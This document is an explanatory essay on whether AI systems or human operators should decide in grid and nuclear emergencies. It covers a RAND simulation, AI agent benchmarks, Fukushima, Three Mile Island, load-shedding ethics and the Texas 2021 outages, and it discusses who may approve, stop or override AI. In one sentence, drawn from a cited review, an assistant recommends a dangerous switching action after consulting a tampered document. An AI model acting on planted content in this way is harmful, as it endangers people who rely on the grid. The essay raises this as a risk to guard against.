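RAND, an American research organisation, warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a disaster that its training data represents poorly. It also reports simulations in which a grid's performance slipped as more of its operators gained AI, but these results are not evidence of the same problem.

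The simulations come from a RAND working paper that has not gone through peer review. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model with two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much demand to serve. All of them pursue their own gain, but they pay a heavy penalty if total production and consumption don't match. At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to choose a new action. The probability of action *a* is

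exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(*T* × *u*(*a*′)) over all available actions *a*′

where *u* is the operator's payoff and *T* sets how strongly the choice favours the best action. Bad actions are unlikely but never impossible.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose any possible action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues varied the number of AI operators from one to twelve of each kind and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few AI operators, total welfare rose towards its maximum and the grid stayed fairly stable. As the share of AI operators grew, welfare rose faster, but more runs then fell into a worse state and stayed there.

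AI operators had a wide range of options, so their occasional bad choices could be very large, and the next operator often couldn't compensate. Operators without AI made only small mistakes because they were limited to nearby actions. When Tapia and colleagues gave AI operators the same limit, the runs became stable, but welfare was lower than in the runs with few AI operators. Three other advantages of AI did not cause the same decline: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best action.

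This model represents AI as a longer list of options, so there is no training data for events to fall outside. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and spreading blackouts, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results before they changed it. In the simulation, operators without AI have fewer actions to choose from. Their understanding isn't modeled, although RAND's summary describes them as struggling to make sense of the others' moves.

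The results are more relevant to the premise that unexpected situations occur, because they suggest that AI could create them. Many systems that each work acceptably may together push a grid into a state that no operator planned. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limits on where AI is used. They also suggest that a central authority might restore the grid by coordinating several operators at once, but they didn't simulate this.

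### The general-purpose models of 2026

The controllers described so far each learned one task. Large language models and the agents built on them are trained much more broadly and can read a manual, run a simulator, notice that a plan has failed and try another. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes such systems from narrow AI partly by this ability to adapt in context. They seem to do some knowledge-based work in Rasmussen's sense, though he was describing people. A critic could argue that the premise that AI performs poorly describes an earlier generation of systems.

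Tests on grid problems give the critic some support. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair a computer model of a solar plant. The model failed all eight of its quality tests, and the agents could change only four control settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired it in all ten of their sessions, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

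In another task, agents had to rank ten possible short circuits by danger, simulate the worst three and compare countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every session, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in 90% of them, and Haiku 4.5 in 70%. Median times for the four best models ranged from 5 minutes 43 seconds to 7 minutes 22 seconds. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never completed the task, mainly because it couldn't operate the simulation software.

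*RestoreBench* (2026) tests conditions closer to those of a grid in trouble. It contains 46 snapshots of a simulated grid for which the software can't find a balanced state, and the AI has to identify corrective actions that make one possible again. The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Agents that could act on the simulation generally did better than the same models used as plain chatbots, so chatbot results can understate what a model can do with tools.

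These are unfamiliar cases of familiar problems. Zhang and colleagues fixed the permitted actions in advance and had simulated all ten short circuits themselves, so they knew the right answer. The agents didn't have to discover that the goal had changed or that an important fact was missing from the simulator. Thapa and colleagues describe a wider gap between research, which often uses offline tests in controlled conditions, and the work of infrastructure companies, which must keep old equipment running with incomplete measurements and little time. In their hypothetical example, an assistant recommends a dangerous switching action because someone has tampered with a document it consults. Better reasoning might not help if the assistant has no reason to doubt the document.

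Designers of emergency tools have also been cautious about the tasks they give language models. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), a conventional optimisation program selects which grid sensors to restore after a disaster. The language model calls this program and explains the resulting plan to an operator. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that the nuclear power industry still makes limited use of language models.

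So the premise has no firm support for the newest systems. The tests show considerable skill on new engineering problems, but they don't show how well a model would run a real grid through an event outside its simulator. That lack of testing gives a company good reason not to hand over command, though evidence that the systems would fail would be a stronger reason.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The belief that people do better is based largely on past crises, although experiments on operators with AI support can test parts of it. Fukushima Daiichi is a difficult case because much of what the staff needed to follow their procedures had stopped working.

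On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and emergency generators started. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost their battery power, so their control room went dark and most instruments stopped.

TEPCO's emergency procedures relied on instrument readings and on valves that operators could move from the control room. If one reactor lost power, the plan was to draw power from a neighbouring reactor, but the neighbouring reactors had none to spare. The instructions for venting, which means releasing steam and gas to lower the pressure in the containment around a reactor, also relied on electricity. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission (2012) reported that diagrams were missing from the manual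 for severe accidents.

The staff improvised. They wired batteries from cars and buses to the instruments to read water levels and pressures. They studied drawings by torchlight to find which vent valves a person could open by hand, then sent teams into the reactor building. One team opened its valve, but high radiation forced another to turn back. Workers eventually opened the remaining valve with a portable compressor. They also pumped water into the reactors with the plant's fire engines.

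The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, asked his staff shortly after five in the afternoon to consider using fire engines, but the water didn't start flowing until about four the next morning. The Japanese government's investigation committee, which reported in 2011 and 2012, attributed part of the delay to the emergency plan, which didn't assign this task to any team.

When fresh water ran short on 12 March, Yoshida turned to seawater. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged the hoses, and pumping began only at about seven in the evening. Meanwhile, officials at the prime minister's office were discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. A TEPCO executive there telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the government had not yet agreed. TEPCO's headquarters supported the order. Yoshida announced over the video link that pumping would stop, but it continued because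 he had quietly told the man in charge of it beforehand to ignore the announcement.

Yoshida's judgement was sound, since an uncooled reactor was the greater danger, and many people remember him as the person on the spot who was right when his superiors were wrong. But his decision probably made less difference than they assume, because the core of reactor 1 had already melted by then, and TEPCO later found that much of the water from the fire engines had leaked into other pipes.

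Other human decisions that week made matters worse. Reactor 1 had an emergency condenser that could cool it without pumps. Conventional safety logic closed the condenser's valves when the power failed, and for hours the site's managers believed it was still working. None of the operators on duty had ever used it in real operation. At reactor 3, operators stopped an emergency pump by hand on 13 March because they feared it would break. They expected to switch to another source of water, but could not lower the reactor's pressure enough to use it, and the reactor went almost seven hours without water.

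At Fukushima, people found resources outside any control system, such as car batteries, and used them for purposes that nobody had planned. Software that depended on the plant's instruments would have had little information to work with, and it could not have moved equipment. This supports keeping capable people on site, but it is weaker support for giving them every decision, because AI with a working power supply might have helped them to recognise that the condenser had stopped. The accident involved no AI, so it can't show that people would outperform one.

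### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, automatic equipment responded correctly and people overruled it. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of reactor 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A lamp on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

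After about two minutes, the falling pressure triggered the emergency cooling pumps, which began to force some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that regulates its pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely. Within a few minutes they had switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than a tenth of the full rate.

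The pressuriser level was misleading because water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser while the system as a whole was losing it. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have remained fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

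The operators thought they recognised the situation, but they were following a rule that did not fit it. The automatic system did not depend on a diagnosis, because it added water when the pressure fell too far, whatever the reason. This simple rule worked for a combination of faults that confused trained staff.

This machine was also conventional automation, so it doesn't show that a trained model would have interpreted the plant's condition correctly. A model trained on normal operation might have made the same mistake about the pressuriser. The automation also wasn't uniformly better than the staff, since the accident grew out of the failure of an automatic valve.

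The event was also less new than it seemed in the control room. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned about the error, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

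### How people remember improvisation

These accidents don't show that people generally perform better in unexpected situations. People seem to have an advantage when they must find new resources, do physical work or change the goal. Their advantage is doubtful when they must diagnose a hidden fault from misleading instruments, and Three Mile Island suggests that a simple automatic rule may be safer in such cases.

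Even this assessment relies on stories that people chose because of how they ended. Yoshida's refusal to stop the seawater injection is famous. The decision to stop the pump at reactor 3 is much less well known, although in both cases staff acted on their own judgement under terrible conditions. People call an operator's departure from procedure initiative if it saves the plant and an error if it damages it. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in experiments published in 1988, in which participants rated the same decision, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, as better if it turned out well.

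Whether improvisation works can also depend on circumstances. At Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant a few kilometres down the coast, workers laid about nine kilometres of temporary cable by hand and brought all four reactors under control. They deserve the credit they received, but their plant had kept one outside power line and most of its instruments. Comparing the two plants therefore gives only weak evidence of which staff improvised better.

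The record also underrepresents successes. Investigators study accidents, so they seldom hear about operators who noticed something odd and prevented one. Automatic protection that works leaves little record either. A fairer comparison would include every time staff departed from a procedure or overrode a machine, and what they knew at the time. Harmless cases matter because they can expose dangerous mistakes early, as at Davis-Besse, where operators made the same mistake that ruined another reactor eighteen months later.

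## Ethical trade-offs over who bears the loss

People could disagree about who should lose power even if they understood a failing grid perfectly. Sharma and Pursiainen treat such ethical trade-offs as a reason for human command, in addition to the failure of data and procedures. This reason is weaker if people settle the priorities in advance, because an AI system could then select the districts to cut.

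### Technical and ethical trade-offs

An ethical trade-off is a choice in which every available action harms someone and technical facts alone do not settle who should bear the harm. Many trade-offs in control rooms are more ordinary. In the cases Mussi and colleagues collected, grid operators want to use as much renewable power as possible and avoid emergency orders to thermal power stations, but they also need to keep their own workload manageable. Air traffic staff can reroute aircraft at short notice, which makes the network more responsive but harder to plan. The people involved mostly share these aims, so a better forecast or simulation can often resolve such trade-offs.

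If people agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to do, their disagreement is about values, which are the ethical part of the decision. A rail dispatcher, for example, may have to hold either a freight train or a high-speed train. Software can predict how long each plan would delay each train, but that prediction doesn't determine whether a ten-minute delay for 400 passengers matters more than a late delivery to a factory. The stakes are low in this case, but the same kind of choice during a winter power shortage can kill people.

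A choice stops being an ethical trade-off if someone finds an option that harms nobody, so grid operators look for such options first. For example, they call on customers who have agreed in advance to use less power in an emergency. Operators begin load shedding when these options run out.

### The weights in an optimiser

An optimiser is software that searches for the option with the lowest total of some quantity. For load shedding, the problem in its simplest form is:

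minimise Σ *w*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

subject to Σ *x*ᵢ = *R*, with 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *d*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the power cut from district *i*, *d*ᵢ is the district's demand, and *R* is the total reduction the grid needs. The function *h*ᵢ gives the harm that a cut causes in the district, and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that harm. The optimiser looks for the set of cuts with the smallest sum of weighted harms. A real program would also include the limits of the power lines.

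Engineers can calculate *R* from the shortage and estimate parts of *h*ᵢ, such as lost production or spoiled food, from surveys and past outages. But they can't get *w*ᵢ by measuring the grid, because the weights express how much one person's loss should count against another's. Leaving the weights out is still a decision, because it sets each one to 1 and so counts a dollar lost by a factory the same as a dollar lost by a pensioner.

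Setting *h*ᵢ also involves ethical choices, since someone must decide which harms to count and in what unit. Economists often measure the cost of an outage by what customers would pay to avoid it. A rich household can pay more than a poor one for the same warmth, so under this measure the rich household gets more protection even before anyone chooses a weight.

A trained AI controller may contain no explicit list of weights, but it still has priorities. These come from the score or the past decisions its designers chose for training, and they are harder to find than a number in a formula.

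### A choice between two districts

In this invented example, a grid operator must cut 100 MW for two hours and can take all of it from either of two districts. An outage costs 4,000 dollars per megawatt-hour in the residential district and 12,000 dollars in the industrial one. The cut amounts to 200 megawatt-hours, so the loss would be 0.8 million dollars in the residential district or 2.4 million in the industrial one. An optimiser that gives equal weight to a dollar lost in either district would cut power to the homes.

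Now suppose that 40 residents depend on medical devices at home, such as ventilators, and that the outage costs left them out. Someone adds a weight for each of them. The choice flips only if this weight exceeds the difference in losses divided by the number of residents:

(2,400,000 − 800,000) ÷ 40 = 40,000 dollars per person

At 39,000 dollars, the homes lose power. At 41,000, the factories do.

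This figure is better understood as a risk of death multiplied by the value of preventing a death than as the price of a life, because most of the residents would probably survive two hours without mains power. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 13.2 million dollars in 2023 for its cost-benefit analyses. On that valuation, the choice reverses if the outage raises each resident's risk of dying by more than about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly one death per 330 such residents. Doctors and device makers could estimate the risk, but someone has to decide the value of preventing a death. Some people would reject the multiplication altogether because they think nobody should face a risk of death to spare factories a financial loss.

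The right weight also depends on how long the cut lasts. If the devices have three-hour batteries, a six-hour cut is much more dangerous than a two-hour one. The gap in financial losses only triples, to 4.8 million dollars, which puts the threshold at 120,000 dollars per person. The medical risk could grow far more than that, so a weight chosen for a short cut may be badly wrong for a long one.

Other rules would share the loss differently.

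| Rule | Who loses power | Financial loss | The 40 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest financial loss | Homes, for two hours | $0.8 million | Two hours without power |
| Never cut off medical devices | Industry, for two hours | $2.4 million | No outage |
| Equal time | Each district, for one hour | $1.6 million | One hour without power |
| Lottery | One district, for two hours | $1.6 million on average | An even chance of two hours without power |

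A ban on cutting off medical devices still trades money for safety. Here it adds 1.6 million dollars to the loss to protect 40 people, and it would require the same extra loss to protect one. Equal time looks attractive if the batteries last longer than an hour. If a company had given the residents spare batteries beforehand, it could have cut off the homes with much less danger, probably for a small fraction of 1.6 million dollars.

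Whoever sets the weight decides which district loses power. A programmer at a software supplier might set it unknowingly by leaving a field at zero. A grid company has the necessary data, but it may also have a commercial interest in favoring its largest customers. An operator could set it without having the right to rank one district's needs above the other's. A regulator or an elected government has a stronger claim to set it because it acts for both districts and can choose the number before anyone knows where the shortage will occur.

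### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold froze power stations and gas equipment in Texas while households turned up their heating. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how people decided on the power cuts. The report is by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, decided how much power utilities had to cut. Just after midnight on 15 February, power stations began to fail faster than its operators could compensate. The operators first called on customers that had agreed to reduce their demand. At 1:20 a.m. they ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW, and by 2 a.m. the total had reached 10,500 MW.

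In between, the frequency, which should stay close to 60 hertz in North America, was below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of further generation, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT area. The lowest reading was 59.304 hertz, just above the 59.3 hertz at which other relays would have begun to cut off customers automatically.

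The size of the cut was close to a purely technical decision, because a much smaller cut could have left everyone without power. The choice of which customers to cut off was less technical, and transmission and distribution companies made it rather than ERCOT. They selected the circuits under emergency plans that they had to prepare in advance.

Those plans excluded circuits with critical customers, which state rules defined to include hospitals, police and fire stations, important water and wastewater facilities, and people with life-sustaining equipment at home. The exclusion covered the whole circuit, so a household could keep its power because it shared that circuit with a hospital. Other rules required companies to spread the automatic cuts geographically so that no area would bear too much of the loss.

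AI did not make any of these choices. Control-room staff ordered how much load to shed, the companies chose which circuits to disconnect, and relays with fixed settings were in place as a last defence. The Texas case can therefore show where ethical decisions arise in load shedding, but not how well an AI system would make them.

The companies intended to rotate the cuts so that each group of customers would lose power only briefly. But by 7 p.m. on 15 February, ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, far more than the rotation plans allowed for. At least a quarter of the load had to remain available for automatic cuts in case the frequency fell again, and the critical circuits were also exempt.

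FERC and NERC put the ordered cuts at 14% to 28% of peak load. If the critical circuits carried another quarter of the load (a figure assumed for illustration), half would remain for rotation. A 28% cut would then leave each remaining circuit off 56% of the time, even with perfect rotation. In practice, companies struggled to rotate the cuts at all and had to use some of the circuits reserved for automatic cuts.

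More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Both load shedding and storm damage caused the outages. At least 210 people died, and the outages contributed to most of these deaths. The causes of death included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Circuits were protected from load shedding for good reasons, but each protected circuit lengthened the outages for people still in the rotation.

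The lists of critical customers also left out most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed, partly because a site had to notify its utility to be listed. When some of these sites lost power, gas supply to power stations fell further. Power losses of all kinds caused a little over a fifth of the decline in gas production, and the inquiry couldn't separate the effect of load shedding from that of the weather. Of the gas-fired units with fuel problems, 60% had been affected before the first cut, so load shedding didn't start the gas shortage.

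After a similar storm in 2011, investigators recommended a review of critical gas facilities. An optimiser using the same customer lists in 2021 would have made the same mistake, whatever its ethical weights. The missing technical information affected how many people lost power and for how long.

### Who lost power in Texas

A later study, *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (2021), examined how the outages were distributed among neighbourhoods in Harris County, which includes Houston. It found larger and longer impacts in areas with more low-income or minority residents, although there were exceptions. The published version identifies 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as significantly affected. The median household income in these tracts was $40,853, compared with $56,429 across the county. The median share of Black residents was 20.43% in these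 tracts and 12.01% across the county, while the median share of Hispanic residents was 43.58% and 38.01% respectively.

The study used unusually low population activity to infer outages, but activity could also fall because people stayed indoors or left for somewhere warmer. Better data is hard to get because outage records tend to disappear quickly and rarely cover small areas (*Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, 2022).

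Other studies support the general pattern but differ on the details. *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025) cites an analysis of the same storm that found longer outages in lower-income and more Hispanic areas, with moderate inequality between places. A 2023 study cited in *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) found that minority status mattered more than income, and that minority groups lost disproportionately more power at every income level.

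None of these findings shows that a utility deliberately gave poorer or minority districts a lower weight. Storm damage, the age of local equipment and the location of hospitals could all produce such a pattern. Outages can also be unequal when nobody chooses which circuits to cut. In New York City, outages caused by rain and snow lasted an average of 12.4 hours in the most socially vulnerable neighbourhoods and 7.7 hours in the least vulnerable ones, according to research cited in *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US*. Whatever caused the pattern in Texas, an AI system that learned from the records there could repeat it in every later shortage.

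### Research on fairer cuts

Most grid planning models still don't meaningfully account for social equity, as *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* observes. A simple remedy is to give vulnerable groups more weight, but then someone must decide who counts as vulnerable.

*Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* shows that whether vulnerable people bear more of the loss depends on who is counted as vulnerable. The study covers preventive shutoffs, in which utilities, notably in California, switch off power lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting fires. It simulated a five-day shutoff in June 2021 on a model of the Texas grid. Indigenous residents lost 2.52% of their electricity, compared with 1.22% for the average resident, while low-income residents as a group lost less than average.

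The study then compared ways to spend money on making lines safer, so that utilities would need fewer shutoffs. Two official indices of vulnerability directed spending to communities that scored as disadvantaged overall, but this failed to reduce outages for Indigenous communities. Limiting the share of power that each group could lose worked better. In the load-shedding formula, this would mean adding a constraint for each group:

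power cut from the group ÷ the group's total demand ≤ *f*

Lowering the limit *f* forces the optimiser to spread the loss more evenly, but may increase other harm. People still have to choose *f* and decide which groups to count. A group that nobody lists gets no protection, much like the gas sites in Texas.

A more realistic measure of harm removes some of the unfairness. The two-district example assumed that the second hour of an outage does as much damage as the first. During a freeze, homes cool and batteries run down, so the later hours are usually worse. Suppose harm equals the square of the duration in hours. Cutting off one district for four hours then causes 16 units of harm, whereas cutting off two similar districts for two hours each causes 4 + 4 = 8. An optimiser that minimises this measure would rotate the cuts without a separate fairness rule.

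The same reasoning favours rationing, in which customers keep a limited supply instead of losing all of it. *A Preliminary Study on the Role of Energy Storage and Load Rationing* (2021) simulated the Texas shortage and estimated that customers went without 920 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It concluded that storage alone could hardly have prevented the outages, which makes ways of sharing a shortage more important. A household might manage with enough power for a small heater and a medical device, but rationing requires the utility to limit each customer's consumption separately, which a circuit breaker can't do.

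### Whether moral judgement can be written down

The main philosophical argument for leaving these choices to people is that moral judgement cannot be fully codified. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make this argument about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that however carefully someone writes a list of moral rules, following it will sometimes be wrong, and that a person with good moral judgement can recognise those cases while a machine that only follows rules can't.

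Keeping the power on at hospitals is a sensible rule for load shedding. But a hospital could be evacuated and its patients moved to a school that is not on any list of protected sites. A person who knows why the rule exists would protect the school. Adding a rule about evacuated hospitals would cover this case but not other unforeseen ones.

AI has changed since 2015, and the argument now needs an extra step. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including moral argument, rather than working from a list of moral rules. A model might well infer that the school now needs protection if someone told it about the patients. So even if morality can't be codified, a machine might still be able to learn to judge such cases. To find out how well a model does so, we would need to test both it and human judges on the same difficult allocation decisions.

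Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that even a machine that judges well can't act for moral reasons. They compare it to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but fights out of racial hatred. Many people would object to sending him into battle even if he never chose a wrong target. The argument is somewhat weaker for a power grid, because a weapon kills the person it selects, whereas load shedding harms people as a side effect of protecting everyone else. Residents of a district that loses power may care more about whether the choice was fair than about the motives behind it.

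They may, however, feel entitled to an explanation from someone who had to answer for the decision. An AI system can produce a justification, but it can't lose its job, face voters or sacrifice anything by apologising. For infrastructure, this is the stronger of the two arguments because it doesn't depend on how good AI systems become.

A person does not have to choose the circuits during the emergency, because someone can be answerable for a rule as well as for a single decision. In Texas, ERCOT's load-shedding orders rose from 1,000 to 10,500 MW in forty minutes, too fast for anyone to weigh each neighbourhood's needs. People had made most of the ethical decisions earlier, when they defined critical customers and wrote the plans.

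### Rules agreed in advance

Doctors have long used such rules in triage, deciding the order in which to treat patients when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. In 2015, a New York State task force published guidelines for allocating ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic. Hospitals would first exclude patients who were very likely to die soon even with a ventilator. They would then rank the others by a score of organ function and reassess them after 48 and 120 hours. If there were too few ventilators for patients of equal priority, hospitals would choose among them at random.

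The guidelines assigned these decisions to a triage officer or committee instead of the bedside doctor. The doctor could then keep advocating for the patient, and the patient's chances would depend less on which doctor was on duty. Grid operators could benefit from a similar separation, because an operator who follows an agreed rotation list doesn't have to decide on the spot whether to cut power to her parents' district.

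Rules written in advance can also be unjust, but people have time to challenge them. Alabama had an older plan that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Disability groups complained early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and in April 2020 the federal health department's civil rights office announced that the state had withdrawn the provisions. If a doctor had made the same judgement privately, the public might never have found out.

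The medical comparison is limited because a triage officer has information about individual patients, while a grid operator mostly sees circuits that each supply hundreds or thousands of people. Power companies can also rotate outages between districts, whereas hospitals can't usefully switch a ventilator between two patients every hour. Rotation avoids some of the hardest triage questions as long as the shortage is small enough for it to work.

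The codifiability argument still applies to cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, such as the evacuated hospital. A reasonable compromise is to make the agreed rule the default and let a person depart from it for a stated reason. An AI system could apply the default, since rotating thousands of circuits is tedious and tired people make mistakes doing it. The exceptions would need someone with information from outside the grid and the authority to act on it.

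### Danaher's case for delegation

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) questions whether people should always bear the burden of these choices. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can fully resolve. A doctor who can save only one of two patients wrongs the other in some sense, even if she chooses well. Danaher explains this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that people drop a belief when they discover it is false, but an obligation they couldn't meet stays with them as regret.

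Danaher argues that reasonable people's uncertainty about the right weights is enough to make such choices painful. This would apply to the choice between the two districts even if the right weights could settle it and leave nothing to regret. People can then deny the conflict, take responsibility and live with the consequences, or delegate the choice. Delegating to another person moves the distress to that person. Danaher's example is the moderators who review disturbing posts for social media companies.

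As far as anyone knows today, machines feel no distress. Delegating a tragic choice to a machine could therefore spare people the guilt, and the unfair blame that often falls on whoever had to decide. But sometimes nobody will be responsible for the outcome. Danaher thinks society should occasionally accept this responsibility gap.

He would have people delegate only choices that really are tragic, and only to a system that they have good reason to consider reliable and able to deal with the competing values. He also wants people to keep making enough hard choices themselves to maintain their moral skills. The reliability condition is hard to meet in unexpected situations, where evidence about the system's performance is weakest.

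Danaher considers the objection that a lottery would be just as painless and much simpler. He accepts lotteries for finely balanced cases but thinks some choices require weighing many unequal considerations, as when a health service divides its budget among hospitals. Load shedding often requires such weighing, because a district with a water pumping station shouldn't have the same odds of losing power as one with empty offices.

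Another objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Courts in the United States have used software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers showed that such scores can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so a designer has to choose among them explicitly. Someone who types 40,000 dollars into a load-shedding program also has to make an explicit choice. Danaher concedes this but replies that designers could build systems that weigh the values without revealing how.

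That reply is unconvincing for public infrastructure. Hidden weights would have made it harder to discover that the Texas lists omitted gas sites or that a vulnerability index failed Indigenous communities. People who go without heating through no fault of their own also have a strong claim to know why.

Danaher is more persuasive about control-room operators. Blaming an operator for a choice with no good option is unfair, and fear of blame could delay cuts that must happen within minutes. But a published rule would relieve the operator of much of this burden, whether a person or a machine applies it, and residents could question the officials who approved it. Such a rule could be combined with Danaher's suggestion that social insurance compensate people for unexpected harm. In the invented example, cutting off the homes spares the industrial district 2.4 million dollars, part of which could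 pay for the residents' losses. That money could cover spoiled food and lost wages, but it could not make up for a failed ventilator.

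## Authority to decide and to overrule

Even a well-designed rule for load shedding needs people who can change it and someone who may set it aside when it stops making sense. People often say that a human should have the final say over an AI system, which involves at least four separate powers that organisations usually give to different people.

### The four powers

Setting limits means deciding in advance what an AI system may do. In the earlier example of a city short of power, the crisis director did this by allowing two-hour cuts and protecting hospitals. Regulators and engineers normally set most limits long before an emergency.

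The authority to approve an action is narrower than the authority to decide. The operator who confirmed each switching step could refuse a step, but she couldn't change the goal the software was working towards.

Stopping the system means taking the AI out of service. The person on shift needs the authority to do this, because nobody else is close enough to do it in time. That authority doesn't include the right to decide what happens next. An operator might be allowed to switch off the load-shedding software but not to choose which district loses power afterwards.

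Departing from the rules means doing something that a procedure or law ordinarily forbids, because obeying would do more harm. This is different from overriding a machine, though people easily confuse the two. An operator upholds the rules when she overrides software that misreads the rotation list and cuts power to the wrong district. If the software follows the list correctly and she overrides it to keep the power on at a school full of patients, she is departing from the rules, and being able to stop the software does not authorize her to do that.

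The table shows who holds each power in three existing arrangements. The collision warning and the grid's protective relays are conventional automation, while the California shutoffs use machine learning to advise people.

| Power | Collision warning in an airliner | Load shedding in North America | Preventive shutoffs in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Regulators and the warning's designers | Regulators, and the companies that write emergency plans | The state regulator and the power company |
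| Approve an action | Nobody, since the crew must follow the warning at once | Control-room operators | A company officer |
| Stop the system | The crew, but only where a procedure or the aircraft's performance requires it | Control-room operators, by ending the order | The officer, by disregarding the models |
| Depart from the rules | The pilot in command | The federal energy secretary, for some legal limits | The officer, for the company's own thresholds |

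### The pilot, the ship's master and the grid operator

International aviation rules give the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft", which means where it goes and how. American regulations are more explicit about emergencies. If an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, the pilot "may deviate from any rule of this part", meaning the general rules of flight, "to the extent required" to deal with it. The regulator can demand a written report afterwards.

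A ship's master is protected against interference from employers, whereas the American pilot's clause is about rules. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, neither the owner nor anyone else may "prevent or restrict" the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. An owner who is losing money from a delay can't order the ship into a storm. A similar clause would have helped the superintendent at Fukushima, who hid from his headquarters that he was still pumping seawater.

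Grid operators in North America also have strong powers, but of a different kind. The reliability standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". Companies that receive an instruction must carry it out unless it "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The standard EOP-011 requires emergency plans that include load shedding that operators control manually. So when ERCOT's staff ordered utilities in Texas to cut 10,500 MW of load in 2021, they needed nobody's permission, and the utilities had no right to refuse on the grounds that the cuts would be unpopular.

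NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as "a command by operating personnel". Software could calculate how much load to shed and draft the order. But an order that an AI system issued by itself would not fit this definition, and a utility probably would not have to obey it.

Load shedding is drastic, but it follows the rules, and the standards give operators nothing like the pilot's general permission to break them. In the United States, the energy secretary holds part of that power and can order power stations to run in an emergency even if they exceed pollution limits. ERCOT requested and received such an order on 14 February 2021, the day before the cuts began. A company that wants its operators to depart from a rotation list for good reason would have to write that permission into its own plan, which could not override the law.

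Each of these powers binds the people around the person who holds it. SOLAS binds the countries that have joined it, and they apply it to ships under their flag. In the United States, federal regulators enforce the aviation rules and the grid standards, with penalties for violations.

The aircraft pilot and the ship's master are imperfect models for critical infrastructure. Each commands one aircraft or ship and shares its danger with everyone on board, so their interests mostly match those of their passengers. A grid operator who cuts power distributes harm among strangers without sharing it. This is a reason to give operators firm authority over how much load to cut but less freedom to choose which customers lose power.

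### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a crew over southern Germany received one order from a person and the opposite order from a machine. The crew obeyed the person, and 71 people died. A rule that a person should always prevail over a machine would have required the same choice.

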